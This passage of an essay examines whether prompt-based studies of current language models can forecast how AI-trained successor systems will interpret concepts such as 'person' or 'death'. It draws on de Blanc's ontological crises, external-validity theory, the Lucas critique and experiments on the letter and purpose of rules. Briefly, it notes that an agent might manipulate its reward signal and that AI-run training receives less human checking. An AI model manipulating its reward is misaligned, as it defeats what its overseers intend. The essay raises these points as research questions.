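# Can today's language models show how successor AI systems will interpret human concepts?

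## The question: predicting how later AI systems will apply concepts that come apart

A language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. It writes replies by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train it in two stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts billions of the program's internal numbers to improve its predictions. In post-training, people or other models write sample answers, rate the model's replies or set it tasks with checkable results, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers again to make the preferred behaviour more likely.

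Pre-training and post-training both affect how a model uses a word such as "person" or "harm". In pre-training, the model learns from a vast number of examples of how people have applied the word, including their disagreements over it. Post-training then makes some of those uses more likely and others less likely.

Researchers mostly study the result through prompt-based studies, in which they give a model a written question or scenario, the prompt, and record its reply. They usually do this with many scenarios and several models. When a rule's wording does not settle a scenario, the replies are evidence of the model's interpretive behaviour, which is how it applies a rule or a value term to such cases, in answers or in actions. These studies are inexpensive, and anyone with access to the model can repeat them. But they record the behaviour of the model tested, and much of the interest in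 them comes from worry about future systems.

A successor here means a later AI system, more capable than today's, whose training was largely designed or carried out by earlier AI systems. The next model a company releases might not qualify. Who did the training matters because that is when a model learns how to apply a concept. When people write the examples that teach a model what counts as ending a life, other people can read them and object. But an earlier model that writes the examples and grades the answers may pass on its own interpretation of the concept, perhaps slightly changed, with fewer people checking.

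### How far AI already builds AI

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development as automation of that work. By that loose standard, AI has been helping to build AI for some time. A system has to meet a much stricter standard to count as a successor.

The most detailed company figures come from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with a prototype index of how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February, and that AI at least collaborates in more than 90% of it. The index uses a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved)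 to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude has not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

A Claude model graded Claude's share of the work, so the 26% figure calls for some caution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then examined how staff and models carry out those tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The figure also does not separate out the work that shapes how a model interprets rules and values, which is the part that matters here.

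METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, followed with an outside assessment in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with most of the acceleration due to AI. Human researchers remain in control and use the models largely as research assistants, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), reads the assessment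 as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

No self-trained successor is available to test yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and adds "We are not there yet". But the wait may be short. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took no part in the assessment, uses it to argue that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. The company's stock-market filing, quoted in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), says only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" that threshold. Researchers outside the company also lack access to the relevant models, because The Indian Express reports that the ones behind the speed-up are unreleased. An academic who tests a public Claude model this month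 is therefore studying an older system than the ones Anthropic uses to build its next model.

### Concepts that come apart

A world model is the set of objects, properties and regularities that a system uses to predict events. Human concepts depend on those regularities more than people notice. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim, in *Concept Extrapolation*, that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of correlated features and to nothing more fundamental.

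For most of history, a person whose heart had stopped also stopped breathing, never woke again and began to decay, so it made no practical difference which of these a doctor meant by "death". That changed when mechanical ventilators spread through hospitals from the 1950s. A machine could now keep a patient's blood supplied with oxygen, and so keep the heart beating, after the brain had permanently ceased to function. The old concept didn't settle whether that patient was dead, because nobody had ever needed it to. Franklin and colleagues use the opposite case, in which a patient's heart can stop during a transplant and the patient can be walking about the next day. They write that a police AI that had learned the older definition would arrest transplant surgeons.

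Concept fragmentation happens when a richer world model shows that features one concept had grouped together can occur separately, so the old concept no longer settles which cases it covers. With ventilators, the change came from technology, and everybody could see it. A successor could also fragment a concept by understanding the world better than people do and distinguishing two things where its makers had seen only one.

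A second example is easier to work with because no established practice covers it. Suppose a person's mind can run as software, and one person exists as two running copies. An AI system must follow the rule "do not end a person's life", and someone instructs it to delete one of the copies.

Every human death so far has both stopped a conscious process for good and removed from the world the memories, character and plans that made up that person. Deleting one running copy does the first without the second, assuming the copy is conscious, which many would dispute. The rule's wording does not settle the matter, since "a person's life" could mean either the conscious process or the memories, character and plans. Its purpose is not much help either, because people made such rules to protect persons from destruction, and whether a person has been destroyed is what is in dispute.

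A system that keeps acting has to handle the broken concept somehow. We call each way of handling it a resolution, and there are six main ones.

| Resolution | Applied to the copied person | Does the rule forbid the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one fragment | Only the stopped process counts, or only the loss of the memories and character | Yes if the process counts, no if the memories and character do |
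| Require all | A life ends only when the process stops and the memories and character are gone too | No |
| Accept any | Either loss is enough | Yes |
| Weight them | The stopped process counts for, say, 0.4 of a death and the lost memories and character for 0.6 | In part: a strong enough reason could outweigh 0.4 of a death |
| Ask someone | The system holds off and puts the question to an operator, a court or the copies themselves | Until an answer comes |
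| Drop the concept | The system stops reasoning about "ending a life" and decides by consent, say, or by suffering | The rule no longer does any work |

Two systems can resolve a concept differently and still reach the same verdict, so a study that records only verdicts can miss the difference. A system that accepts any fragment forbids the deletion, and so does one that keeps only the conscious process. To tell them apart, a researcher needs another case, such as a proposal to erase a person's memories and character while the conscious process runs on. The first system forbids that and the second allows it.

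Whether a way of resolving a concept is cautious depends on the case. For the copied person, accepting any fragment of the concept as sufficient looks careful because it protects both copies. For "death" in a hospital, the same approach is less cautious, since the more conditions count as death, the sooner doctors may stop treatment or remove organs. American law roughly follows this approach. The model statute of 1981 accepts either the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing or the irreversible loss of all brain function. We could therefore infer little about how safely a model behaves from a finding that it "prefers inclusive readings" unless we knew what depends on the concept in each case.

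### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc (2011) treated this problem mathematically in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, well before anyone could pose it to a language model. He argued that an agent's goal is defined in terms of a model of the world, which he calls an ontology. Formally, the goal is a utility function, which assigns each state in the model a number for how desirable it is. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, the function may no longer apply to anything. De Blanc's example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal is no longer well defined. He called this an ontological crisis. A human example, from the forum LessWrong, is a believer who loses faith in God and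 finds that goals built on that faith no longer make sense.

One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because the inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected this approach because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent might learn to manipulate.

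His own proposal works on small models with a finite number of states. For each action the agent can take, a table T gives the chance of moving from any state to any other. A further table A gives the chance of each sensor reading in each state. Write 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. The procedure looks for a map φ that takes each new state to old ones, with probabilities where the match is uncertain. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states to which φ sends it:

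U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o), summed over the old states o.

Everything now depends on the choice of φ. De Blanc wanted the two models to be able to stand in for each other. So he added a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones (he writes it as an inverse of φ, though it need not be one). To predict the result of an action in the new model, one should be able to translate the state into the old model, take the action there and translate back, and the same should work in the other direction. Sensor readings should match as well. The procedure picks the φ and ψ that minimise the total mismatch:

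Σ over actions [ D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts what another set produces. It is zero for a perfect match and infinite if something happens that the prediction had ruled out. (The formula in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which does not fit the sizes of the tables; this version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

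He tried it on an agent that believes its corridor has four squares, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five squares. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several local optima. The best one mapped each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one and split the middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. Under that mapping, the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

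The corridor is an easy case because the goal is on a square that remains after the change, but the copied person is harder. Suppose the old model has two states, "present" with value 1 and "gone" with value 0, and the new model has three: two copies running, one copy, and none. Two copies naturally map to "present" and none to "gone", while φ maps the single copy to "present" with some probability p. The new values are then 1, p and 0, so the moral question reduces to the value of p. Deleting the first copy lowers the value by 1 − p, which is nothing if p is 1 and as much as a death if p is 0.

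The value of p depends on what the agent can observe. Suppose the agent has two actions: waiting, which changes nothing, and deleting, which removes one copy in the new model and the person in the old. On the transition terms alone, p = 0 fits better than p = 1, with a mismatch of about 3.4 against 4.4, mainly because a single deletion in the old model takes a person from present to gone. Adding a perfectly reliable sensor that detects whether anyone answers to the person's name reverses this. Somebody still answers when one copy is left, which the map with p = 0 rules out, so its mismatch becomes infinite and the procedure chooses p = 1. If the sensor is replaced by a register that shows whether a deletion has taken place, the procedure chooses p = 0. With the same goal and the same facts, the agent reaches opposite conclusions about whether deleting a copy matters, depending on which instrument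 it has.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it is not computationally tractable for large models. The toy case also shows that nothing guarantees that the best predictive match is the right moral reading, and more computing power would not change that. An old goal and a new world model do not determine how the goal applies in the new model. Something else has to, and a study of interpretive behaviour tries to observe it. In de Blanc's agent it is the mismatch formula, which anyone can read. A language model has no explicit list of states or utility function, so whatever determines its interpretation is a product of training that researchers have to infer from behaviour.

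Later work moved from translating a whole goal to extending single concepts. Franklin and colleagues use "model splintering" for roughly what is here called fragmentation. Their remedy, "concept extrapolation", carries a concept into the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Their examples come from medicine and machine learning. In one, agents learned a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right, and they kept running right after testers moved the coin. Training had never separated "reach the coin" from "go right", so the agents could learn either. This example shows well how a system can learn the wrong fragment of a concept. But the remedy doesn't settle the case of the copied person, because protecting the conscious process and protecting the memories and character each preserve part of the meaning. Franklin and colleagues also hold that systems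 must keep retraining after deployment and that evaluators should retest them at regular intervals. If so, a study of one model goes out of date even if the model has no successor.

### From a study to a prediction

Suppose a researcher describes the copied person to a current model, and the model replies that deleting one copy would break the rule. Forecasting from this reply that successors will refuse such deletions takes four inferential steps. Whether those steps hold is a question of external validity, meaning whether a finding holds for systems, cases, settings and measures other than those studied. If each step had an independent 80% chance of holding, the forecast would hold about 41% of the time.

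1. From one wording to a stable disposition. The reply might change if the prompt used "shut down" for "delete", or listed the permissive answer first. It might also echo published arguments about duplicated persons, which philosophers have been producing for decades. Until the reply survives such changes, it tells more about the prompt than about the model.

2. From familiar cases to new ones. The copied person is strange, but people can describe it, and a model has probably met something like it in its training text. The fragmentations that matter most in a successor may involve distinctions that no human has drawn, and so cannot write into a prompt. A researcher has to assume that the model's way of resolving known cases extends to those.

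3. From answers to actions. Answering a question about deletion costs the model nothing. A system that manages a crowded server, with a task to finish and a delete command available, may never raise the question of what a life is. How a model says a concept applies and how it treats the concept when it chooses what to do are separate measurements.

4. From this model to its successors. A finding could pass the other three tests and still describe only one product of one training process. Successors will differ in capability, in their world models and in who trained them, all at once. Researchers can compare the model generations that exist so far, but people directed the training of all of those.

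## When a finding about one group of systems holds for another

A forecast about successors takes a result from systems researchers can test and applies it to systems they cannot. Evaluators of schools and welfare programmes worked on this kind of inference long before language models existed. The definition of external validity given earlier closely matches the 1963 definition by Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley, which Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) quote in *External Validity*. The psychologist Lee Cronbach used a similar list of units, treatments, outcomes and settings, which Cronbach and Shapiro (1982) applied to programme evaluation in *Designing evaluations of educational and social programs*.

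Units are the people or things that receive the treatment. In a prompt-based study, the units are models and the treatment is the scenario. In the case of the copied person, the study and the forecast differ under every heading.

| Heading | In the study | In the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A handful of current models | Successors, none of which exists yet |
| Treatments | A written scenario about deleting one of two copies | Any situation that brings the rule into play, including ones nobody has described |
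| Outcomes | A reply that the researcher codes as "forbidden" or "allowed" | What the successor does to the copy |
| Settings | One exchange with nothing at stake | A long task with tools, deadlines and other AI systems |

A result can hold when each heading is changed separately and still fail when two change together. Cronbach (1975) discussed an example from education in which the effect of a teaching method depends on the pupil's ability. Researchers teach two groups by different methods and plot each group's results against an ability score taken beforehand. If the two lines have different slopes, no single figure describes how much better one method is. Similarly, adding a rule's purpose to the prompt might change how weak language models read the rule but make little difference to strong ones. An average over today's models would then be a poor guide to a successor stronger than any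 model tested.

*External Validity and Evaluation Research* (Bernstein, Bohrnstedt and Borgatta, 1975) lists a threat that the four headings do not obviously cover, that some kinds of participant drop out of a study more than others. The equivalent in model studies occurs when researchers discard refusals, because the score of a model that refuses most of the scenarios then comes only from the few it answered.

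Often nobody knows which conditions a result depended on. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, describe Endostatin, a drug that shrank tumours in a Boston laboratory in the late 1990s. Other scientists could not repeat the result, even when the laboratory shipped them the drug. They succeeded only after visiting the laboratory to learn how to make, store and handle the drug, and where and at what angle to inject it.

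It is unclear what population a study of language models samples. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a single model by its architecture, the starting values of its parameters and its training data, and finds no clear principle for what would count as a representative sample. Researchers study the models that are available, rather than drawing them at random from a register as a medical researcher can with patients.

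### Reweighting a result for a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim study the assumptions that would justify applying a finding about one group to another. They complain that writers on external validity rarely state these assumptions and mostly list threats to validity instead. They suggest that this is because citing threats makes a researcher sound prudent, while spelling out an assumption invites criticism of it.

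In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in every age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can calculate the New York result without a second trial:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z), summed over the age groups z.

P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York. The term do(x) means that the experimenters set the treatment to x instead of observing who took it. The result at each age comes from Los Angeles, and only the mix of ages comes from New York. In an invented example, 20% of treated patients under 50 recover, as do 40% of those over 50. A city where 30% of people are over 50 then has a recovery rate of 26%, and a city where half are over 50 has a rate of 30%.

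Demographers have made adjustments like this for a century. Pearl and Bareinboim added an account of when such adjustments are legitimate, and they show how easily they go wrong. Suppose the trial recorded language proficiency instead of age, proficiency has no effect on the treatment or the outcome, and New Yorkers score differently. The Los Angeles result carries over unchanged if New Yorkers differ because they learn languages at a younger age and the two cities have the same age distribution, but it needs adjusting if they differ because New Yorkers are older. Both situations can produce the same data, so researchers have to choose based on what they know about causes.

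Pearl and Bareinboim make that knowledge explicit by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving the outcome unmarked amounts to claiming that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. If every variable is marked, no finding transfers.

To apply the formula to language models, let x be an instruction to follow a rule, y a broad reading of one of its terms, and z the kind of case. The following figures are purely illustrative. Today's models read the term broadly in 80% of the cases that humans have discussed. Only 10% of a successor's cases are of that kind, and the other 90% turn on distinctions that nobody has discussed. If r is the rate of broad readings in the undiscussed cases, the successor's overall rate is

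0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × r = 0.08 + 0.9r.

Nobody has measured r, so it could be anything from 0 to 1, and the successor's rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. Testing ten times as many discussed cases would make the 80% more precise but barely narrow the interval. The interval also assumes that successors will interpret the discussed cases as today's models do, and without that assumption it runs from 0% to 100%.

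A researcher with good reason to think that r is at least 0.5 could raise the lower end to 53%. The obvious way to get evidence for this is to invent new cases and test current models on them, but this helps only with distinctions that humans can draw.

The language-proficiency problem also applies here. Suppose a researcher sorts cases by how exotic they look, but the models' readings depend on how much training text they had about each case. A successor with different training text could then read equally exotic cases differently from those models, and the reweighted figure would be wrong.

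### The extrapolator's circle

It is hard to know whether successors will interpret even the familiar cases as today's models do. In *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls this kind of difficulty the extrapolator's circle. Researchers study a stand-in, such as a rat, because they cannot study the target directly. To justify applying their findings to the target, they have to show that the stand-in resembles it in the respects that matter. But if they already knew that much about the target, they would not need the stand-in. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews Steel's book partly for its bearing on language models.

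A common way around this problem is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. But people who know very little about the target systems will have few such reasons, so the assumption allows them to extrapolate the most. It would therefore let anyone forecasting successor systems apply many findings about today's models to them with little evidence that they hold.

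Steel replies that researchers can compare the mechanism in the stand-in and the target at a few well-chosen stages, without knowing all of it. He calls this comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxins, which caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People with more exposure to aflatoxins get more cancer, but that is only a correlation, and a trial on humans would be unethical. So researchers compared how the three species break the substance down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells, the remaining product bound to DNA and produced a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better stand-in, without having to follow the whole process in a living person.

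They did, however, have human cells and a population already exposed to the substance, whereas nobody has any part of a successor system to test. The nearest substitute is to compare existing models and see which mechanisms persist when size and starting values change.

Trott did this for one simple mechanism. An attention head is a component that sets how heavily a model draws on each earlier token (a word or part of a word) while processing the current one. Some heads, called "1-back" heads, put most of their weight on the token immediately before. Trott looked for them in Pythia, a family of small open models. He used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each size that differed only in their random starting values. He calculated the average share of each head's weight that went to the preceding token at 16 points during training.

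The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, in models of all four sizes. A single curve fitted to the strongest head in every model accounted for 95% of the variation. The heads' location in the network was much less consistent. In larger models, they emerged earlier and more steeply and reached a higher peak. These differences between sizes were regular, which is encouraging for forecasters. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which examines how models work out the intended sense of an ambiguous word, takes the similar precaution of repeating its experiments across random starting values and in a larger model.

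A 1-back head is very different from the mechanism behind a model's reading of "person". Any model that predicts text benefits from keeping track of the previous token, so we would expect training to keep producing 1-back heads. Trott suggests that mechanisms are good candidates for generalising when they are closely tied to the tokens a model works on and researchers have not defined them in advance by abstract human concepts. The mechanism behind a model's reading of "person" meets neither condition. Post-training, which differs from company to company, also affects that reading.

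Steel's method suggests one useful experiment. Researchers can already imitate training by an earlier AI system by having a current model train a small one. They could then compare how the two interpret the same term. If the interpretation changed after one round of training, there would be little reason to expect it to stay the same over many.

### When the process behind a pattern changes

Even a correct account of a mechanism can go out of date. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. Then landowners found that two crops required a faster harvest, and that renting machines was better than hiring field workers. Wages for poorer villagers fell, and wealthy farmers no longer needed the feasts and harvest bonuses they had used to secure labour. A prediction based on an accurate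 description of the village economy before the project would have been wrong, because the project changed that economy.

Lucas raised the same kind of objection to the economics of his day in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists had fitted large sets of equations to past data that gave good short-term forecasts. They then used the equations to predict the effects of a different policy, such as permanently higher inflation in exchange for lower unemployment. Lucas argued that the good short-term forecasts were no evidence that the equations could do this. The numbers in the equations came from people's decisions, which depended on their expectations, and a new policy would change those expectations.

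Household spending gives a simple illustration. Suppose that households spend a fixed share k of their permanent income, which is roughly what they expect to earn in the long run, and that each year's actual income also includes a temporary gain or loss. A statistician who compares spending with actual income will find that an extra pound of income goes with this much extra spending:

k × V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

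V₁ is the variance of permanent income and V₂ the variance of the temporary part. If k is 0.9 and the variances are equal, the figure is 45 pence. If a new policy then removes three quarters of the temporary variance, the figure rises to 72 pence, although households still spend 0.9 of their permanent income. Forecasts that relied on 45 pence would have done well until the policy changed.

Lucas also noticed that forecasters kept adjusting their equations to fit recent errors. This kept the next forecast accurate, but long-run forecasts could still be wrong by any amount. Someone who tests every new language model and updates a trend line could predict the next release equally well. We would learn little from that record about what happens when AI systems take over the training from people.

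Lucas's objection still applies to language models, although the comparison with economics is imperfect because his households look ahead and a model's readings can change without any foresight. Training fits a model to the examples and grades it receives, so a change in who supplies them can change the result. Developers do look ahead, and if they began training models to pass a test of how models read "person", the test could stop being a good predictor. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem with cholesterol, which might start out as a good predictor of heart disease. Once it is known as one, manufacturers rush to sell products that lower it, and the old relation between cholesterol and disease may no longer hold.

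Lucas proposed basing economic models on the factors underlying people's decisions. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, lists these "deep parameters" as tastes, technology and resource constraints. It also argues that the models economists built in response are still open to Lucas's objection. For language models, the counterpart would be a rule that predicts, from a set of training examples, how the resulting model will interpret a term. Such a rule could hold whether a person or an AI system wrote the examples.

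### Putting a probability on the whole chain

A second illustrative calculation combines the four steps from a study to a successor. Suppose that the finding has only two possible values, such as "reads the term broadly" and "reads it narrowly", and that each step may reverse it. Let the probability of a reversal be 0.1 for rewording the prompt, 0.1 for moving to new cases, 0.2 for going from answers to actions, and 0.3 for going from today's models to successors. (The 0.1 for new cases is generous, given how little anyone knows about r.) If the reversals are independent, the prediction is right with probability

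(1 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4) / 2 ≈ 0.58.

Each factor is 1 − 2p, where p is that step's chance of a reversal. A step with p = 0.5 contributes a factor of zero, which makes the prediction a coin toss however reliable the other steps are. All four steps hold only 45% of the time. The remaining 12 percentage points or so of the prediction's chance of being right come from two or four reversals that cancel out. They can cancel because the finding has only two possible directions, whereas in the earlier 41% estimate a single failed step was enough to make the forecast fail.

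The formula also gives a rough idea of where research would help most. Eliminating every error from wording and from new cases would raise the chance of a correct prediction from 58% to 62%, while halving the risk in the last step would raise it to 63%. Most prompt-based work focuses on wording and new cases, where there is less to gain, because those are the errors researchers can work on.

Correlated errors can change the answer a great deal, even when the four probabilities stay the same. If all the reversals share one hidden cause, so that the more fragile steps reverse whenever a less fragile one does, the prediction is right 90% of the time. In 20 of those 90 percentage points, however, the prediction is right only because two or four reversals cancel out, and nobody should trust the same reasoning on the next question. If the reversals never happen together, the prediction is right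 only 30% of the time.

Correlated errors also limit what a researcher gains by testing more models. Suppose nine models each predict correctly 58% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. If they all make the same errors because they learned from much the same text, the vote is no better than one model. Sampling a single model repeatedly helps even less. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns against treating 1,000 replies from one model as replies from 1,000 participants.

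### Whether the test measures interpretation at all

The calculation depended on the assumption that the original study had measured how models interpret the term. Whether it had is a question of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Lin's review, which first appeared in 2025, combines construct validity with external validity in a "dual-validity framework" for psychological research on language models. The framework draws on psychological testing, which is concerned with what a score means, and on experimental design, which is concerned with what causal conclusions a study supports. Lin argues that research on models needs both because a model's reply often serves as both the measurement and the experimental result.

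A finding can have one kind of validity without the other. If every model's answer, under every wording, were that deleting one copy of the copied person would break the rule, that would be strong evidence that the finding generalizes across current models and prompts. Yet those answers might reflect only caution about irreversible actions, in which case the study would show nothing about how the models interpret "a person's life". To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs cases in which the broad reading permits the drastic action, such as those involving the definition of death in hospitals. Conversely, a study might measure one model's reading of the term very well but tell us nothing about any other model.

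Consistent answers do not establish what a test measures. Lin gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading every time, though we learn little about the water from it. Inconsistent answers do limit what a test can show. If repeated runs of a test correlate at only 0.40, its correlation with anything else cannot exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. Small changes in wording make many measurements of language models much less consistent than human tests are usually required to be, and Lin points out that evidence of consistency does not carry over to a new version of a model.

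Lin wants researchers to test external validity by checking whether a result holds across prompts, tasks, model families and versions, and, where the models stand in for people, in the human population too. For example, agents built on language models have reproduced human behaviour in bargaining games but not the "wisdom of crowds", which depends on people making independent errors. Researchers cannot run any of these checks on a system that does not exist yet, though comparing versions comes closest to doing so.

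Some authors use "external validity" in a different sense. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave a questionnaire about online shopping to four older models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, and report that the answers generally met their standard of external validity. That standard is whether the pattern in the models' answers matches the pattern in human answers, so a model could meet it without being a guide to its successors.

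Researchers can also easily make general claims by accident. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes a checklist for researchers that distinguishes an existence proof, which shows only that at least one model behaved in a certain way at one time, from any claim that the behaviour would recur. Attributing a trait to a model is a claim of the second kind. By that standard, "this model reads 'person' broadly" is a general claim and needs evidence beyond the replies in one study.

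Forecasts about more capable systems can go wrong when test scores mostly reflect model size instead of the trait being tested. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes this problem in tests of ability. Psychologists infer a person's underlying abilities from how scores on many tests rise and fall together, but the same method applied to language models tends to produce an "ability" that is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns built a statistical model that treats size as a separate influence on ability and allows for measurement error, and it predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately than an existing method based on scaling. The same problem could affect studies that score models on how broadly they read a term. If larger models score higher because they follow long scenarios better, the trend across sizes reflects reading comprehension,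 and extending it to successors would not predict how they interpret the term.

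## Experiments with rules and concepts in hard cases

A rule has a letter, which is the literal meaning of its words, and a purpose, which is what its makers wanted to achieve. The two usually agree, but in 1958 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described a case in which they don't. A town bans vehicles from its park, and some residents want to mount a working army truck there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but whoever wrote the ban probably didn't have memorials in mind.

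Researchers now put cases like this to ordinary people and to language models. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports five such experiments, with 13 models in total. In one case, restaurant managers put up a notice, "Dogs are forbidden", to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers, and four people then come in.

| Who comes in | Breaks the letter? | Defeats the purpose? |
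|---|---|---|
| Vicky, with her noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| Louis, who has a disability, with a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Paula, with a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Josh, with a friend who has come for lunch | No | No |

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each person had broken the rule. The researchers used the same four combinations for three other rules, about vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals, for a total of 16 cases. Because the design varied letter and purpose separately, they could calculate how much each affected the ratings.

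### New cases that no model had seen

Earlier studies had found that models' ratings closely follow people's, but the cases and results were already on the web, so a model could have done well by repeating its training data. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of 16 cases to match a published set. In the published restaurant case, a blind man brings a guide dog and another customer brings a naughty monkey. The matching case in the new set has the service dog and the parrot.

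In the first experiment, 115 people and four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) rated one set or the other. Each model did so in 240 separate runs. The new cases went online after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

A rule's letter and its purpose both affected the ratings of people and of every model, in both sets of cases. Among people, breaking the letter added about 3.1 points to the rating in the published cases and 2.8 in the new ones. Nunes and colleagues had predicted that the two sets would give the same result, and they cannot say what makes the new cases different. All four models nevertheless shifted in the same direction as people, with breaking the letter adding between 3.1 and 4.2 points in the published cases and between 2.6 and 3.5 in the new ones.

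Nunes and colleagues treat this shared shift as a sign that the models picked up a subtle difference in content that the researchers had missed. That may be right, but the evidence is fairly thin. The shift among people was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.036). The models also gave more weight to purpose in the new cases, and the researchers report no such change among people. The models might have stuck more closely to the rules' wording in the published cases because those cases were familiar, while people shifted for some other reason. In that case, the two groups would have had an even chance of shifting in the same direction. The four models also don't count as four independent confirmations, since they learned from much the same text.

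The new cases are better evidence against plain memorisation, because a model that could only repeat stored answers would have had none for Paula's parrot. But replacing a monkey with a parrot rewords a familiar problem, and legal writers have discussed vehicles in parks for more than sixty years. In the reweighting formula, these still count as cases that humans have discussed, so they provide little evidence about r, the rate of broad readings in cases nobody has discussed.

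### Different prompts and a reversed scale

The second experiment used newer and mostly smaller models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. The researchers tested four versions of the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before any question. They also reversed the scale in half of the runs, so that 1 meant "strongly agree" and 7 meant "strongly disagree". A model that always answered 6 or 7 when someone broke the letter of a rule would give the opposite verdict on the reversed scale.

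These changes affected the ratings, but letter and purpose still influenced them under every prompt and on both scales. The letter again had less influence in the new cases. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was at least 0.775, with a median of about 0.91. It was higher for the new cases than for the published ones, whereas memorised answers would produce the opposite pattern. By this time the new cases were online too, so Nunes and colleagues no longer claim that these models had never seen them.

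A correlation of 0.91 does not necessarily show close agreement about hard cases. Suppose people's average ratings were 6.5 for Vicky's noisy dog, 5 for the service dog, 3 for the parrot and 1.5 for the lunch guest. A model that ignored purpose might give ratings of 7, 7, 1 and 1. Its correlation with the human averages would still be 0.92, because the correlation depends mostly on the easy cases and does not measure how far apart two ratings are. These figures are invented, but they have roughly the balance between letter and purpose that the experiments found. The better evidence that models take purpose into account is that it had a separate, significant effect on every model's ratings.

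The models' answers varied much less than people's. For a typical case in the first experiment, human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.16, against 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus. This gap remained even though the researchers had set each model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to match the human spread as closely as possible. Some models gave the same answer to a case in every run. People disagree about the service dog, and a model that reproduces only their average opinion leaves out that disagreement. If one successor handled such cases for millions of users, they might all get the same verdict, even though the public is divided and only leans towards it.

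The researchers also had to discard a good deal of data, so the published results describe only the runs they kept. They excluded more than a quarter of GPT-4o's ratings from the first experiment, mostly because the model had failed an attention-check question. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash produced usable answers for only 61% of the ratings it could have given.

### Instructions about time

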